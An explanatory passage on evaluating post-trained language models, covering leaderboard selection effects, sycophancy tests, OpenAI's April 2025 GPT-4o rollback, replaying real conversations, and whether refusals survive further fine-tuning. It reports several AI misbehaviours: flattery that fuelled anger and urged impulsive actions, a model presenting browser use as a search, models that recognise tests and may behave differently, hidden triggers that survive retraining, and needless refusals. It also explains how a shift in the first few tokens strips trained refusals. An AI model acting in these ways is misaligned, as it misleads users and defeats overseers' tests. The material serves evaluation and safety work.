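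Developers can also enter several versions and publicise the best result. If ten versions are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, the highest will be nearly 4 points too high on average. The version on the leaderboard may also differ from the one people can use, as it did in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation and released a different one.

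### Instructions, lost skills and named faults

Programs can check whether an answer follows exact instructions, such as a word limit or a required file format, without a judge. These checks are repeatable and take few resources, but they cover only the form of an answer. For example, sentence B is false but would pass a check that the answer is one sentence long.

Tests for lost skills should cover abilities that preference training did not target, such as mathematics, coding and languages other than English. Small losses are hard to detect. If two models each answer about 80% of 500 questions correctly, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 5 points either way when the analysis treats the two sets of results as independent. Comparing the results question by question can detect smaller losses. Suppose the new model fails 30 questions that the old one answered correctly, and correctly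 answers 15 that the old one failed. The net loss is 3 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 5.6, so the decline is probably real.

Developers need to test for both harmful answers and needless refusals, since a model that refused everything would pass a test for harmful answers alone. OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both. It builds its hardest safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the scores do not estimate how often faults occur in ordinary use. Choosing cases this way also tends to make a new model look better than the earlier ones, because some of the earlier failures were due to chance.

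Sycophancy takes several forms, and a test of one can miss the others. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes tests of whether a model sides with the user over a friend, shifts its position to match the user's, prefers an idea because it is the user's, or accepts delusional statements. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), researchers applied three other test sets to several model families after each stage of training. On mathematics and medical questions, pretrained models already had high rates of one form of sycophancy. In every family, the final model agreed with the user's opinions more than the pretrained model did. Emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply at instruction fine-tuning.

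A good test also includes users who are right, such as a pupil who says the Great Wall is in China. A model that contradicts this pupil has learned to disagree with users rather than to correct their mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Experts who talk freely with a model can notice faults that no test covers, and a trial with a few users shows how people react to it. OpenAI did both before releasing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but the updated model still flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fullest account of what happened.

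The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

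OpenAI did not publish the weights of these rewards, but the pupil's request shows how changing them can matter. Suppose the main reward scores the short correction, A, 0.4 above the false sentence, B, and the thumbs data scores B 0.6 above A. If the thumbs data makes up 20% of the total reward, A leads by 0.2. If it makes up half, B leads by 0.1, even though neither reward has changed. At β = 0.1, this shift would take the ideal policy from about one false sentence for every 12 short corrections to about 1.6 false sentences for every short correction.

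Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks:

- Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. None of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance.
- The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about direct harm by malicious users.
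- Expert testers had no specific instruction to look for sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- In the trial, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

OpenAI measures such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, side-by-side preferences and usage. The thumbs data was also part of the new reward, so the trial partly repeated the training signal. If users like flattery, a flattering model will score well in both training and the trial. The experts' unease was more independent evidence, but OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as wrong.

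The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to experts' conversations with the model, improve its offline tests and user trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Finally, it promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

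These changes mainly concern how OpenAI detects a bad model. In its account, OpenAI does not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward. Better tests can stop a faulty model from reaching users, but the next training run may again push the model towards agreeing with them.

### What OpenAI has reported since

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. It had trained the model not to agree excessively, using examples that would normally lead it to do so. OpenAI also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction, which is a good reason not to base a release decision on satisfaction.

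Users soon complained that GPT-5 was too cold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI added more phrases such as "good question" and found no increase in flattery in internal tests. GPT-5's optional personalities had also met OpenAI's standard for sycophancy. They included the "Nerdy" style behind the goblins, a problem that sycophancy tests aren't designed to detect.

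Outside tests suggest that sycophancy has decreased but not disappeared. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-5 pushed back more than ChatGPT-4o and was less sycophantic, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 6%, because the prompts and definitions differ. The same audit found about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones in an August version of GPT-5 accessed through the API, and roughly the reverse in an October version. Test results therefore apply to a particular version, and can go out of date while the product's name stays the same.

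Brief tests may also miss harms that develop over a long conversation, according to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026). The study gave five models the same escalating delusional conversation at three lengths, then had people rate the models' answers to clinically worrying prompts. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro fell into a high-risk group. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. It found in August 2026 that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide.

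OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI now says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds, and that its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. In September 2026 OpenAI published a wider test, MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and published the results, so the scores are not an independent clinical validation.

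### Replaying real conversations

Fixed tests cover only the faults that someone expected. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for others. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details and the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. It then uses automated tools to check the new answers for faults. After release, OpenAI can compare its predictions with the model's actual behavior.

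The predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Before GPT-5.1's release, the method would also have revealed a new fault in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. For some traditional tests, the figure was nearly 100%. A good score is less reassuring when the model may have recognised the test. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned.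 Apollo concluded that, because awareness was so high and testing time so short, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

Replaying conversations cannot replace the other tests. The method may miss a fault that builds up over many turns, because OpenAI generates only one new answer per conversation, after exchanges that an older model helped to shape. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Smaller tests are much less sensitive. Finding no failures in 1,000 independent answers rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%.

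Some faults will therefore appear only after release. OpenAI now uses judge models to search past conversations for points where a user's mood worsened, and to assess whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it. It uses mood only to choose which conversations to examine, not as a reward, which avoids repeating the mistake it made with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Whether the behaviour survives further training

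A model that passes every test can lose its trained behaviour when someone fine-tunes it again. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small number of harmful examples removed most of the refusals that developers had trained into their models. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, with no harmful intent, also weakened refusals, though less severely. Mixing safety examples into the new data helped but did not fully restore them.

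In later work (2025), Qi and colleagues traced much of this fragility to the first few tokens of an answer. Safety training had changed the probabilities of those tokens far more than those of later ones. The model learned to open with a refusal, but if something got it past the opening, it often continued with the harmful answer.

Suppose a model begins a refusal with probability 0.98 and a harmful answer with probability 0.02. Further training that raises the score of the harmful opening by 5 nats multiplies its odds by about 148, which raises its probability to 0.75. If the rest of the response follows from its opening, this change to one token undoes most of the safety training.

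Qi and colleagues tested two defences. One trains the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that refusing no longer depends on the first few tokens. The other changes the loss used in later fine-tuning to limit how much the model's predictions for those tokens can change. Both made refusals harder to remove and left the model almost as useful, but neither guarantees that the refusals will last. The second works only if the developer controls the fine-tuning, as a company does when customers train a model through its service, because someone who has downloaded the model can use any loss they like.

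Another defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. The resulting models resisted later training on such text much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, but they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. Filtering also cannot protect a habit such as correcting the pupil's false belief, because the model needs to know the belief to correct it.

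Other behaviour is harder to remove. The hidden triggers that Kim and Lee studied often survived further training on clean examples, so fine-tuning can remove a safeguard but leave a planted fault in place. A team that adapts a released model should therefore repeat the refusal, sycophancy and lost-skill tests on its own version, even if its new data is unrelated to safety.
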